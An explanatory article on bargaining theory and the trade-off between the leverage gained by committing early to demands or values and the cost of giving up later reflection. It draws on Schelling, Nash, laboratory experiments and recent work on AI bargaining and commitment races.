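# Committing to values early: bargaining leverage against the cost of skipping reflection

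## What is traded when a party commits to its values early?

In bargaining theory, a party makes a commitment when it gives up, or penalizes itself for using, the option to accept less or change course later. For example, a negotiator might sign away the authority to pay more than a certain price. People can also commit to values, meaning a lasting view of what is worth pursuing and what their resources are for. A party that does this before it has finished thinking about what it values, and before its rival has settled on anything, may get better terms from that rival, but it gives up the chance to think again. Economists have studied commitment in bargaining since the 1950s. Work on committing to values is newer, and much of it concerns advanced AI and the very large resources that people or AI systems might one day divide.

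### A division between two powers

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two great powers, the United States and China, control 10 units of resources each. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) AI is about to make far more resources available. If the two powers reach no agreement, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead, and the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If they agree, they can have 5,000 each.

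Now suppose that one power announces, before any talks, that it has settled its values for good and will devote its share to spreading a single way of life. It has written this aim into its constitution and into the automated systems that will manage the share, so that no later government can revise it, and the project as designed needs at least 6,000 units. The other power is still debating its values at home, such as how much weight to give to animals or to people not yet born. It must choose between 4,000 units and no agreement, and it will probably take the 4,000.

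The early committer has gained 1,000 units over the even split. This gain is its leverage, meaning the extra share a party gets because its rival adapts to its commitment.

Committing early also has two drawbacks. The first is lock-in, which means that later reflection can no longer change what the power does. If its citizens come to believe, two generations later, that a quarter of the project is worthless, they cannot redirect it. They would then value the 6,000 units at only 4,500, and would have preferred 5,000 units that they were free to use as they chose. The second is the risk of breakdown, because the party thought to be waiting may have committed too. If it had bound itself that same week never to take less than half, the two demands would add up to 11,000 units out of 10,000. Neither side could retreat, and both would fall back on the gamble.

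### The surplus and the disagreement point

The room for leverage depends on what each party would get if the talks failed, which theorists call the disagreement point. In a classroom exercise from *The Bargaining Problem* (Housman, 2025), two people try to agree on how to split $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they fail, person A gets $4 and person B gets nothing. Leaving the chocolate aside, agreement adds a surplus of $6. Any split that gives A more than $4 and B more than nothing leaves both better off than if they had failed to agree.

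Nash (1950), in a paper also called *The Bargaining Problem*, offered a way to predict which of those splits they would agree on. He measured each party's gain from the point of no cooperation, which he set at zero, and showed that the only bargain meeting a few reasonable conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two gains. If A takes x dollars, the product is (x − 4)(10 − x), which peaks at x = 7. A gets $7 and B gets $3, a gain of $3 each.

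For the two powers, the disagreement point is the gamble, and how much the gamble is worth to a party depends on its values. Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. To such a power, an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 is worth the same as a certain 100. It would therefore prefer any share above 100 units to no deal, and the possible agreements range from 100 to 9,900 units. A power that cared equally about every unit would value the same gamble at about 5,000 units and would turn down 4,000.

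A party that has not worked out what it cares about does not know its own disagreement point, and neither does its rival. A demand for 6,000 units would succeed against one kind of power but lead to breakdown against the other.

### The demand game and Chicken

The simplest model of two parties making demands is the demand game, which goes back to the model of negotiation in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950). Each party names a share without knowing what the other has named. If the shares add up to no more than the whole, each party gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, each gets its disagreement point, which from here on is zero unless stated otherwise. For example, demands of 60% and 40% are both met, but demands of 60% and 50% leave both parties with nothing.

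Demands of 60 and 40 form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its demand alone. The party that asked for 40 would get nothing if it asked for 41, and only 39 if it asked for 39. But the same is true of 50 and 50, 99 and 1, and every other pair that adds up to 100. It is also true when both demand everything, since neither can then get anything by asking for less. The theory therefore does not determine how the 100 is divided, and Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, looked for the answer in tactics, above all in a party's power to bind itself.

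If the parties can demand only 60 or 40, and they share equally anything that neither has claimed, the demand game becomes Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Demanding 60 is like driving straight, and demanding 40 is like swerving. Each cell of the table lists the party's own payoff first.

| | Rival demands 40 (swerves) | Rival demands 60 (drives on) |
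|---|---|---|
| Party demands 40 (swerves) | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Party demands 60 (drives on) | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A party that knows its rival has irrevocably demanded 60 will yield, since 40 is better than nothing. If it doesn't know whether the rival will hold firm, it has to guess. Compared with yielding, holding firm gains it 10 if the rival yields and loses it 40 if the rival doesn't, so with these payoffs it should hold firm only if the chance of meeting a firm rival is below one in five. In the game of chicken, the traditional way to show commitment is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Kokotajlo (2019) uses that image in *The Commitment Races problem* to argue that parties who reason this way will commit sooner than is good for them collectively.

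### A demand, a rule and a set of values

The announcement in the opening case combined a demand for 6,000 units with a set of values, but a party can commit to either one without the other. A power could insist on 60% and leave open what it would do with that share, or it could fix its values forever and still take whatever share it could get. A party can also commit to a rule for how it will bargain.

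*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, who must split a contested resource. Alice might commit to a bare demand, such as never accepting less than 50%. If Bob has locked in a demand for 70%, the talks fail and each does whatever it had planned to do without a deal. Alice might instead commit to what the paper calls a program, a procedure that takes information about Bob's procedure as an input. In one example, Alice demands everything if it is provable that Bob would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. The paper also counts changes to an agent's own values as commitments. All three are therefore alike as bargaining moves, but they differ in what the agent gives up by making them.

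A party can fix its demand and still be free to reflect. A power that has insisted on 6,000 units and received them can leave them unused for a century while its citizens argue over what they are for. Forethought proposes a similar safeguard for early agreements, which could settle who owns what without settling how it will be used.

Committing to a fixed rule also leaves values open, but it can cause bargaining to break down, just as a demand can. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain. When they meet years later, their different standards lead to war.

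The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can recommend different splits. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units of equal value, and one of them has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product of their shares. Kalai–Smorodinsky divides the units in proportion to the most each party could gain, which is 100 for one and 50 for the other, so they get about 67 and 33. If the party that can use all 100 has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the other to Nash, they demand 67 and 50, a total of 117. Both end up with nothing, even though neither has fixed its values and each asks only for what a respectable theory recommends.

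Fixing values gives up reflection directly, because the party can no longer act on a changed view of what is worth having, even if it goes on thinking. The other two kinds of commitment do so only indirectly, by fixing a party's resources before it knows what it needs. Forethought mentions people who trade away future resources because they doubt they would value having more, and who later see what they could have done with them. They regret the trade because they come to think they reasoned badly when they made it, whatever the outcome, whereas someone who loses a fair bet may still think the bet was sensible.

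### What "early" means

A party can commit early relative to its own reflection, before it has thought matters through. It can also commit early relative to its rival, which depends more on information than on when it commits.

Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. When two parties bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. When they bargain by letter, the oath takes effect on signing, but the other side learns of it only on delivery. A buyer signs for $16,000 on Monday, and on Tuesday the seller, who has not yet received the letter, signs for $19,000. There is no sale, so the buyer gains nothing by committing first. A party that cannot receive messages may even have an advantage, provided the other side knows this, because no news can deter that party from committing.

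Game theorists use "simultaneous" similarly. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that two players choose simultaneously when each chooses without knowing the other's choice. Kokotajlo also bases "first" and "later" on which of the other's commitments a party has learned of by the time it chooses, since each party learns about the other on its own timeline.

A party can also learn what its rival will do without an announcement, often just by thinking about it. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) uses the informal term "logical time" for the order this creates. A chess player who imagines a line of play, sees that it loses, and rejects the move is logically later than the imagined game, because the real move depends on it. Two parties who try to predict each other are competing to be later. Being later can be a disadvantage in Chicken, because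 a driver who correctly predicts that the other will not swerve has no better option than to swerve.

A party that rushes to commit before its rival may also rush to settle its values. Reflection takes time, and in that time the party may learn something, from the news or from its own reasoning, that leaves it no good option except to adapt. DiGiovanni describes an agent that tries to avoid this by not letting itself hear about its rival's commitments until it can make a sophisticated commitment of its own. Such an agent can think for longer and still count as committing early, because it hasn't yet learned what its rival has committed to. DiGiovanni calls this risky, because the rival may do the same, and two carefully considered commitments can conflict as badly as two rash ones.

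### When the question arises

A party can win concessions from a rival by committing to its values early only if there is a surplus to divide between them. Otherwise the rival has nothing to concede, and the party locks in its values without getting anything in return.

The rival must also see the commitment and believe that it will hold. Schelling's buyer wins only if his commitment is irrevocable and plainly visible to the seller. A hidden commitment carries the full risk of breakdown and brings no leverage. One that is easy to undo brings little leverage but also does little harm. If the power in the opening case could repeal its constitutional clause by a simple vote, its rival could hold out for better terms, but its own citizens could change their minds. Permanence makes the commitment credible to the rival but also binds the citizens later. Real commitments fall somewhere between binding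 and empty, but DiGiovanni's model assumes that they are fully credible. It also assumes that neither side has private information and that only two agents interact at a time. DiGiovanni presents all three assumptions as simplifications that matter.

Finally, reflection must be able to change the party's values. Nash's idealised bargainers can accurately compare their own desires for various things and fully know each other's tastes. If further thought would not change those desires, the bargainers lose nothing by committing to them early. A party still working out what it cares about does not fit this description, because it cannot yet make all the comparisons and its rival cannot know preferences the party has not formed.

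## How does committing first win concessions?

The demand game leaves open how the parties divide the surplus. In Schelling's account, each party concedes only if it expects the other not to, and each one's expectation depends on the other's. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Once one party can no longer retreat, its rival no longer has to guess what it will do and can only accept what remains or go without a deal.

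### The house buyer's bet

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. If he simply announces that limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could make the limit true by moving the business, but the house would then be worth $16,000 to him and he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

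Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $17,000, he would spend $22,000 on a house worth $20,000 to him. Any price above $16,000 would leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. If she would have accepted as little as $14,000, she sells. The buyer saves money and never has to pay the forfeit. The forfeit has to be large enough, though. If it were only $1,000, he would still be willing to pay almost $19,000, and the seller could hold out for that.

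Schelling also notes that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, since the third party earns nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Betting with many people at once would make that harder. A commitment therefore works only if the rival cannot easily reach whoever can cancel it.

Negotiators use less artificial versions of the same tactic. Union officials who want a wage of $2 but expect management to offer $1.60 may persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would accept much less. The officials then cannot take a low offer without losing control of the members or losing their jobs. Similarly, a government can get better terms by sending its negotiators abroad under a law that limits what they can concede and that the legislature will not meet in time to change.

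These versions also work only if the rival sees and believes the commitment. A union that stakes its reputation on a wage gains nothing if management can keep both the offers and the outcome secret, and Schelling observes that neither side may know exactly how strong a commitment is. The rival must also still be free to adapt, and it is not if it has already committed itself or if the demand exceeds what it can give. A negotiator who cannot get their own side to accept a deal will not yield to a commitment, however clearly they understand it.

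### The most that a commitment can win

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) uses a simple game to show how much a party could gain if all these conditions held. A proposer and a responder have 12 euros to divide, in whole euros. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder gets nothing, so agreeing creates a surplus of 10 euros.

Without commitment, this is the ultimatum game, in which the proposer makes a single offer and the responder accepts or rejects it. Suppose that both care only about their own money and agree to any deal when refusing would gain them nothing. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first. The responder decides last and gains nothing by rejecting an offer, so they will accept even zero. The proposer foresees this and keeps all 12 euros.

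Now suppose the responder first announces a binding minimum, c. At the last step, the responder must reject any offer below c and will accept c. One step earlier, the proposer can offer c and keep 12 − c, or offer less and get the 2 euros from a breakdown. Offering c is at least as good for the proposer if 12 − c is at least 2, which means c is at most 10. At the first step, therefore, the responder gets c for any demand up to 10 and nothing for a higher one. The responder's best demand is 10, and the proposer accepts the remaining 2.

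Being able to commit first has moved the whole surplus from one party to the other. In general, if only one party can commit, it can demand everything except what its rival would get without a deal. In the opening example of the two great powers, the rival preferred any share above 100 units to no deal, so the power that committed early could have demanded almost 9,900 of the 10,000 units instead of 6,000.

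However, a demand this large can easily fail, because the more a player commits to demanding, the less the rival loses by refusing. A proposer who faces a demand for 10 euros gets 2 either way, so refusing out of annoyance costs nothing. Refusing a demand for 9 costs only 1 euro.

The result also depends on how long the commitment lasts. In Miettinen and Perea (2015), two parties take turns making offers, and before each round both can commit to a share for that round only. When the number of rounds is very large and commitments cost almost nothing, the advantage shifts from the first proposer to the responder. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, the responder gets about 53% and the first proposer about 47%, the reverse of what they would get without commitments. The responder gains only about 5 percentage points because a commitment that lapses after one round can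 do little more than delay the deal, whereas permanently fixed values would not lapse.

### When a party can back down at a price

A party can break most commitments if it is willing to accept the penalty. In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, two bargainers each commit to a share and can later revoke the commitment at some penalty. Under certain assumptions about these penalties, the model has a single equilibrium, in which a bargainer gets a larger share the more steeply her own penalty rises as she backs down further.

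In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) shows how this works in a negotiation that can run for many rounds. Each round begins as a demand game. If the demands are incompatible, a concession stage follows, in which each party decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has left for it. A party that accepts incurs a revoking cost, which grows with the amount it gives up. If both stick to their demands, they try again in the next round, and the delay makes any agreement worth less to them.

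Suppose a union and an employer are dividing 100 units. The employer demands 50 and the union demands 52, so the demands exceed the total by 2. If the union backs down, it loses 4 units for every unit it concedes, while the employer would lose only half a unit. If neither backs down, they expect to split the total equally in the next round, which is worth 45 units to each of them now. The table lists the union's payoff first.

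| | Employer accepts 48 | Employer sticks to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Union accepts 50 | 42, 47 | 42, 50 |
| Union sticks to 52 | 52, 47 | 45, 45 |

The union would get 50 by accepting but lose 8 for conceding 2 units, leaving it with 42. Sticking is better for the union whatever the employer does, and the employer can work this out. If the employer also sticks, it gets 45. If it accepts, it gets 48 minus a penalty of 1, or 47. It therefore accepts, and the union gains 2 units over an equal split.

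The union's demand succeeds because its revoking cost is higher than the employer's. If the union's cost were as low as the employer's, the union would get 49 by accepting and would prefer that to 45. Each side would then give way if it expected the other to stick, as in the game of Chicken, and the union could not count on winning. If both sides had the high cost, the employer would get only 40 by accepting, so both would stick, and the union would get 45 instead of the 50 it could have had.

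Dutta applies the same reasoning to every possible split to find which ones the parties could settle on. If the parties are equally patient and do not delay an agreement that both would prefer to reach now, the employer's share divided by the union's must lie between e/(1 + u) and (1 + e)/u, where u and e are the costs to the union and the employer of conceding one unit. When both costs are 0.5, the union's share can range from 25% to 75%. If the union's cost rises to 4 and the employer's stays at 0.5, the range rises to 73% to 91%. If both costs are 4, the range narrows to 44% to 56%.

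As both costs become very large, the range shrinks to a single division. If the parties are equally patient and value each unit the same, they then split the total in proportion to their revoking costs, so a union whose cost is four times the employer's gets 80%. Dutta identifies this outcome with Kalai's 1977 solution, which fixes the ratio between the parties' gains and differs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution described earlier.

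When the parties reach one of these agreements, neither incurs its revoking cost, just as Schelling's buyer never pays his forfeit. This assumes that both sides know the costs and foresee what the other will do. Real negotiators often have to guess. Dutta lists voters, the incentives of hired representatives and the fear of losing face as sources of such costs, and there are no published figures for any of them.

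How a party presents its demand can also affect how hard it is to back down. In talks with the United States between 1985 and 1988, Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic archipelago. Canadians came to see the dispute as a challenge to their country's sovereignty, and their negotiators had little room to compromise. In a later round, the negotiators avoided the question of sovereignty and were able to retreat from the earlier demand.

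### Commitments that rarely hold

Politicians often announce limits that few people expect them to keep. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labor issues in talks with its creditors. In July he accepted an 86 billion euro rescue package whose terms included pension cuts and a freer labor market. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why negotiators make such announcements if hardly anyone believes them.

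In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each name a price and try to commit to it, but each attempt has only a small chance of binding the party that makes it. The other side sees the attempt but does not know whether it worked. A party that is not bound can insist on its price or compromise, and if both compromise, they agree on a price in between.

Suppose the seller of Schelling's house would accept as little as $14,000, so that the surplus is $6,000. Each party's attempt to commit has a 1% chance of working, and two parties who compromise meet exactly halfway. If a buyer who is free to choose insists on his price and the seller compromises, he saves half of the gap between the two prices. If he insists and the seller is bound, he loses everything he would have gained from buying the house. Because the seller has only a 1% chance of being bound, this loss outweighs the saving only if the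 gap is small. The seller faces the same choice. In equilibrium both are indifferent between insisting and compromising, which requires them to have equal amounts to lose. The seller asks for $17,030, the buyer offers $16,970, and they almost always settle at $17,000.

If the seller's attempts to commit are three times as likely to work as the buyer's, the buyer has more reason to fear a breakdown and gives way more readily. As both chances shrink toward zero in that ratio, the price approaches $18,500, which gives the seller three-quarters of the surplus. Tatur proves that, in general, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash solution, which raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying the two. Here the powers reflect how likely each party's commitments are to hold. Equal chances and equal skill at haggling give Nash's original solution.

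A party with very little power to commit can therefore still take most of the surplus if its rival has even less. Under an added assumption about occasional mistakes, Tatur finds that a party with some power to commit gets its best possible price if its rival has none. The buyer would then pay $14,000 even if his commitments hardly ever held.

In Dutta's model, a bargainer gains from a larger penalty for backing down. In an extended version of Tatur's model, a bargainer gains from facing a penalty more often, but a larger one often brings no further benefit. Tatur's bargainers seldom face a penalty and keep it private when they do, whereas Dutta's always face one and both sides know its size. A public and permanent commitment to a set of values is closer to Dutta's case, and a politician's promise is closer to Tatur's.

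### What people took in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested whether people use this power when they have it. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players in an ultimatum game send a delegate to bargain for them. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, delegates helped whichever party sent them when the other side could see their incentives. When proposers could not observe that a responder had delegated, the responder's share fell because proposers expected the delegate to accept tough offers. This fits Schelling's condition that the rival must see the commitment. Proposers also did better with a delegate even though they were not using one to commit, so commitment cannot explain the whole advantage.

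In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose how strongly to commit. Before receiving an offer, each responder announced a minimum and chose a penalty for accepting less. A responder who announced a minimum of 6 with a penalty of 2 would still gain 1 by accepting 3. Only a penalty about as large as the minimum made the commitment fully credible. Proposers offered more to responders who chose such a penalty, but fewer than 40% of responders did. Responders who disliked unequal outcomes were more likely to choose a weak commitment. A further treatment suggested that wanting to leave more room for a deal was not why responders chose weak commitments.

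Chlaß and Miettinen removed this choice by making every commitment irrevocable. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, to play the 12-euro game for 16 rounds, with a different partner each time. A third of them played the ultimatum game, in which responders entered a minimum acceptable offer that proposers could not see. The main difference for the second group was that proposers saw this minimum before making an offer. In the third group, both players could commit at the same time and then saw each other's commitments. In theory, this last game has several possible outcomes, but a proposer who is at all unsure of the responder's demand does better to wait and take what is left. On that reasoning, responders in both commitment games should demand 10 euros.

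Responders' commitments averaged an estimated 6.4 euros out of 12. The statistical method treats a demand for 6 as anything from 6 to just under 7, so the actual average was probably close to 6, an equal split. Experience hardly changed their demands, which rose by about one cent per round when only responders could commit. Proposers in the ultimatum game demanded much more for themselves, although their incentives were almost the same as the responders' with the roles reversed. When both players could commit, nearly all of them ended up demanding 5 or 6 euros, including the proposers, who had no reason to commit.

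A simple preference for equal outcomes cannot explain this difference, because it should have restrained the proposers in the ultimatum game too. Another theory is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. This explains the moderate demands when only responders could commit, but not why proposers committed to an equal split.

Chlaß and Miettinen find two explanations that fit better. One is reciprocity: people repay a rival who leaves them good options and punish one who takes those options away. The other is a concern for both parties to have similar freedom to choose. In an ultimatum game, the proposer can choose among many offers, but the responder can only accept or reject. A moderate commitment makes their positions more equal. In a questionnaire after the game, participants who reasoned about morality in terms of equal rights also tended to bargain as the second explanation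 predicts.

The visible commitments also prevented many breakdowns. By the last round, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when only responders could commit than in the ultimatum game, and about 26 points more likely when both players could. In the late rounds of both commitment games, almost every pair reached a deal.

If both players were self-interested, being the only one able to commit should have been worth 10 euros to the responder. In the last round, it raised responders' estimated earnings by about 2.3 euros, from 3.6 in the ultimatum game to 5.9. Proposers' estimated earnings fell from 5.9 to 5.7, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Proposers gave up more in each deal but had fewer offers rejected, so the responders' gain came mostly from money that rejections would otherwise have wasted.

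The experiment does not show whether committing to a larger demand would have worked, because no responder demanded 10 euros, which would have left the proposer with 2. In ultimatum games, responders usually reject offers of 20% or less, and 2 euros would have been 17% of the total. The players were students bargaining over small sums, and because their roles were assigned at random, neither side had an obvious claim to more than half. Parties with more at stake, or with less concern for fairness, might demand a larger share.

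## Do fixed values work as a commitment?

The commitments described so far all contain a demand, such as a price, a minimum offer or a share. A party that fixes only its values makes no such demand, but its rival may still have to adapt. The party's values determine which offers it considers worse than no deal, and it will not accept those.

### The least a party will accept

In the opening example of the two great powers, a power that cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings prefers any share above 100 units to the gamble it faces without a deal. Suppose its citizens then come to care above all about a project that needs 6,000 units, and have no use for a smaller share. A deal for 5,999 units would now be worthless to them, whereas the gamble would give them an even chance of completing the project. The least they will accept has risen from 100 units to 6,000 without anyone announcing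 a demand. If the other power still cares about orders of magnitude and understands what has happened, it will offer 6,000 units and keep 4,000.

The effect depends on how much the project needs. If it needed only 50 units, the citizens would accept 50, less than before, because they would rather be sure of the project than have an even chance of it. If it needed 9,950 units, the other power would have only 50 left and would prefer to gamble. Caring about one thing above all therefore brings leverage only if that thing takes a large share of the resources and still leaves the rival better off than without a deal.

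The first power has everything it wants, judged by its new values. Deciding whether the change was good for it requires a standard that does not change with the values. Economists who study this question distinguish between the preferences a player acts on and the payoff it receives.

### Why distorted preferences can pay

*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) studies players whose preferences differ from their true payoffs, for example because they are altruistic, spiteful, overconfident or concerned about status. These players choose whatever best satisfies their distorted preferences, but how well they do depends on their true payoffs.

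One of their examples concerns overconfidence. To illustrate, suppose two firms sell similar products, and each firm's price is 28, minus its own output, minus 0.8 times its rival's output. If both firms maximize profit, each produces 10 units and earns 100. Now suppose one firm always overestimates the price it will get by 3.36. It will want to produce more than before, whatever its rival does, and a rival that knows this will cut back. The overconfident firm ends up producing 12 units and earns about 104, while its rival produces 9.2 and earns about 85.

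The general argument separates two effects of a slight distortion, t. If x₁ and x₂ are the two players' actions and π₁ is the first player's true payoff, the distortion changes that payoff at the rate

(∂π₁/∂x₁)(dx₁/dt) + (∂π₁/∂x₂)(dx₂/dt).

The first term, the direct effect of the player's own change in behavior, is zero because an undistorted player has already chosen the best action, and a small change from that action lowers the payoff by almost nothing. The second term, the effect of the rival's response, is usually not zero. A small distortion in the right direction therefore gains the player more than it loses. Heifetz and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every game of the type they study and almost every kind of distortion.

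The advantage can disappear if both sides have it. Heifetz and colleagues show that when more profitable types displace less profitable ones, both populations in the overconfidence game become overconfident. With the numbers above, each firm would eventually overestimate its price by about 3.6 and earn about 87 instead of 100.

The theorem covers games in which players can adjust their actions slightly and payoffs change smoothly, so it does not cover Chicken. With the payoffs given earlier, a party facing a firm rival gets 40 by yielding and nothing by driving on, so a slight dislike of yielding would not change its choice. It would drive on only if it disliked yielding by more than 40 points. A rival that knew the party's dislike was that strong would swerve, and the party would get 60. In games like this, values work as a commitment only if they outweigh everything the party would lose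 in a breakdown.

The theorem also does not favor any particular values. Spite helps a party in some games where altruism would hurt it, and altruism helps in others. A party that fixes its values because it believes they are right has no reason to expect them to improve its bargaining position as well.

### When the rival cannot see the values

These results assume that each player can see the other's preferences. If a rival cannot see a player's preferences at all, it cannot respond to them, and distorting them only makes the player's own choices worse. Heifetz and colleagues cite several related models in which undistorted players do at least as well as distorted ones when preferences are hidden.

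The theory is less settled when a commitment is only partly visible. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight errors in what the second player observes eliminate the advantage of moving first. Suppose one of the two firms tries to commit to producing 12 units, and its rival receives an occasionally wrong report of that output. If the rival is already certain that the firm will produce 12, it will treat any other figure as an error and produce 9.2 regardless. The firm would then do better to produce about 10.3 and earn about 107. The rival can work this out, so it will not expect 12. The only outputs consistent with this reasoning are 10 and 10, the same as if neither firm had moved first.

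In the demand game, a split of 60 and 40 would still be an equilibrium, but so would the reverse split. A rival convinced that the first mover will settle for 40 can dismiss a report that the first mover is holding out for 60, and the first mover can then no longer choose between the two splits.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose between actions at random. If players can randomize and the errors are small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. The second player can no longer be sure in advance what the first has done, so has a reason to pay attention to the report. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment in which people played four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, with reports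 of varying quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell had predicted. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that if the second player can pay for a more precise report, there is an equilibrium in which the first keeps the full value of committing.

In the overconfidence game, Heifetz and colleagues find that distorted preferences also persist when each player sees the other's preferences imperfectly, as long as the errors have a maximum size. Honest mistakes are therefore a weaker objection than Bagwell's result suggests. Deception is a more serious problem, because any party would like its rival to believe it has values that rule out compromise, and it can easily talk as if it did.

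### Pretending to be stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analyze bargaining between parties who are each either stubborn or flexible. A stubborn party always demands the same share and never accepts less, as the power with the 6,000-unit project would. A flexible party cares only about how much it gets and how soon, but it might pretend to be stubborn.

A flexible party begins by making the same demand as a stubborn one. While it sticks to that demand, its rival cannot rule out that it is stubborn. If it asks for less, it reveals that it is flexible, and the rival, who may still be stubborn, has no reason to concede. Abreu and Gul prove that when the parties can make offers frequently, a party that reveals its flexibility first ends up conceding almost at once. So at every moment, each party in effect either holds out or gives in. The result is a war of attrition,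 in which each side accepts delay in the hope that the other will give in first.

Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives formulas for a simple version. Suppose two parties each demand 60 of 100 units, the value of a deal falls by 10% a year, and each party has a 5% chance of being stubborn. A party that concedes now gets 40. If it waits, it loses 4 units a year but gains an extra 20 if the rival concedes. The two options are equally good if the rival concedes at a rate of 20% a year, and in equilibrium both parties concede at that rate. Since only flexible parties concede, the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. After about 15 years without a deal, each side would be certain that the other was stubborn, and neither would ever concede.

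Pretending gains the parties nothing in this case. A flexible party can expect 40, the same as if it had conceded on the first day, and delay destroys at least a fifth of the total.

The outcome changes if one party has a stronger reputation for stubbornness. Suppose a party is undecided about its values, but its past behavior makes its rival think there is a 20% chance that it is stubborn. The chance that the rival is stubborn is still 5%. In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same time, so the party with the weaker reputation has to concede at the start often enough for its reputation to catch up. Here, the rival concedes immediately 75% of the time. The undecided party gets 60 in those cases and the equivalent of 40 otherwise, for an average of 55.

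The table compares this with other cases. In all of them, both parties demand 60 and the rival has a 5% chance of being stubborn.

| The party is | Rival's estimate that it is stubborn | What the party can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 5% | 40 |
| Flexible | 20% | 55 |
| Stubborn | 20% | 54 |
| Stubborn | 100% | 57 |

With the same reputation, a stubborn party does slightly worse than an undecided party pretending to be stubborn, because the stubborn party never gives up, even when its rival won't either. If it could prove that it was stubborn, a flexible rival would concede immediately, but it would gain only 2 units more than the undecided party gains from being suspected of stubbornness. An undecided party can therefore get much of the leverage of fixed values while keeping its values open.

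But the undecided party cannot freely choose its reputation. If a rival knew that the party had never fixed its values, pretending otherwise would not work. Abreu and Gul show that as the chance that one party is stubborn falls to zero while the other's stays the same, the other gets everything it demands. Demanding more also weakens a party. If two parties each have a 5% chance of being stubborn and one demands 70 instead of 60, that party has to give in immediately about 53% of the time. When both chances are very small and the parties can choose among many demands, the more patient party does better. If delay hurts one party half as much as the other, the more patient one gets about two-thirds of the total, and the parties agree almost immediately.

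In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the theory in the laboratory by introducing stubborn types into the bargaining. Their subjects imitated these types, and the results broadly matched the theory. Some subjects instead opened with demands that already gave way to the stubborn types. A reputation for stubbornness can therefore win concessions from some people before any contest begins. However, the stubborn types in an experiment hold out because the experimenters have arranged it, rather than out of conviction.

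### Values that people refuse to trade

Outside the laboratory, some people hold what psychologists call sacred values, which they will not trade for anything else. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reviews research on "devoted actors," people who identify completely with a group and its ideals. They resist compromise, and neither threats nor rewards easily change their minds. In that respect, their values are as firm as any commitment in the bargaining models.

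In late May 1940, British military planners expected to rescue no more than 50,000 troops from Dunkirk. Britain's War Cabinet nevertheless decided not to negotiate with Germany under any circumstances. Atran attributes this partly to a commitment to liberal values that outweighed the likely losses from fighting on. Hitler offered Britain more generous terms than he offered France, perhaps because of British resolve, but perhaps also because the sea and a navy stood between Britain and the German army. Britain rejected the terms, and Atran acknowledges that it may also have distrusted Germany to keep an agreement.

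A rival who knows someone's sacred values cannot always predict what that person will refuse. Abraham Lincoln believed in a "sacred duty" to end slavery, but early in the American Civil War he gave priority to preserving the Union. He later rejected Confederate offers to rejoin the Union because they would have left slavery in place. To predict his minimum terms, a rival would have needed to know which of his convictions he would put first, and when.

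Outsiders also misjudge how firmly people will hold to their values. In 1941 the US Navy secretary, Frank Knox, expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union within about two months, and the German general Günther Blumentritt later admitted that he too had misread the Russians. In 2022 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. American officials had overestimated the will to fight of the Iraqi army that fled from the Islamic State (ISIS) in 2014. A country's determination cannot win concessions before a war if the attacker discovers it only after the fighting starts, though it may still win the war.

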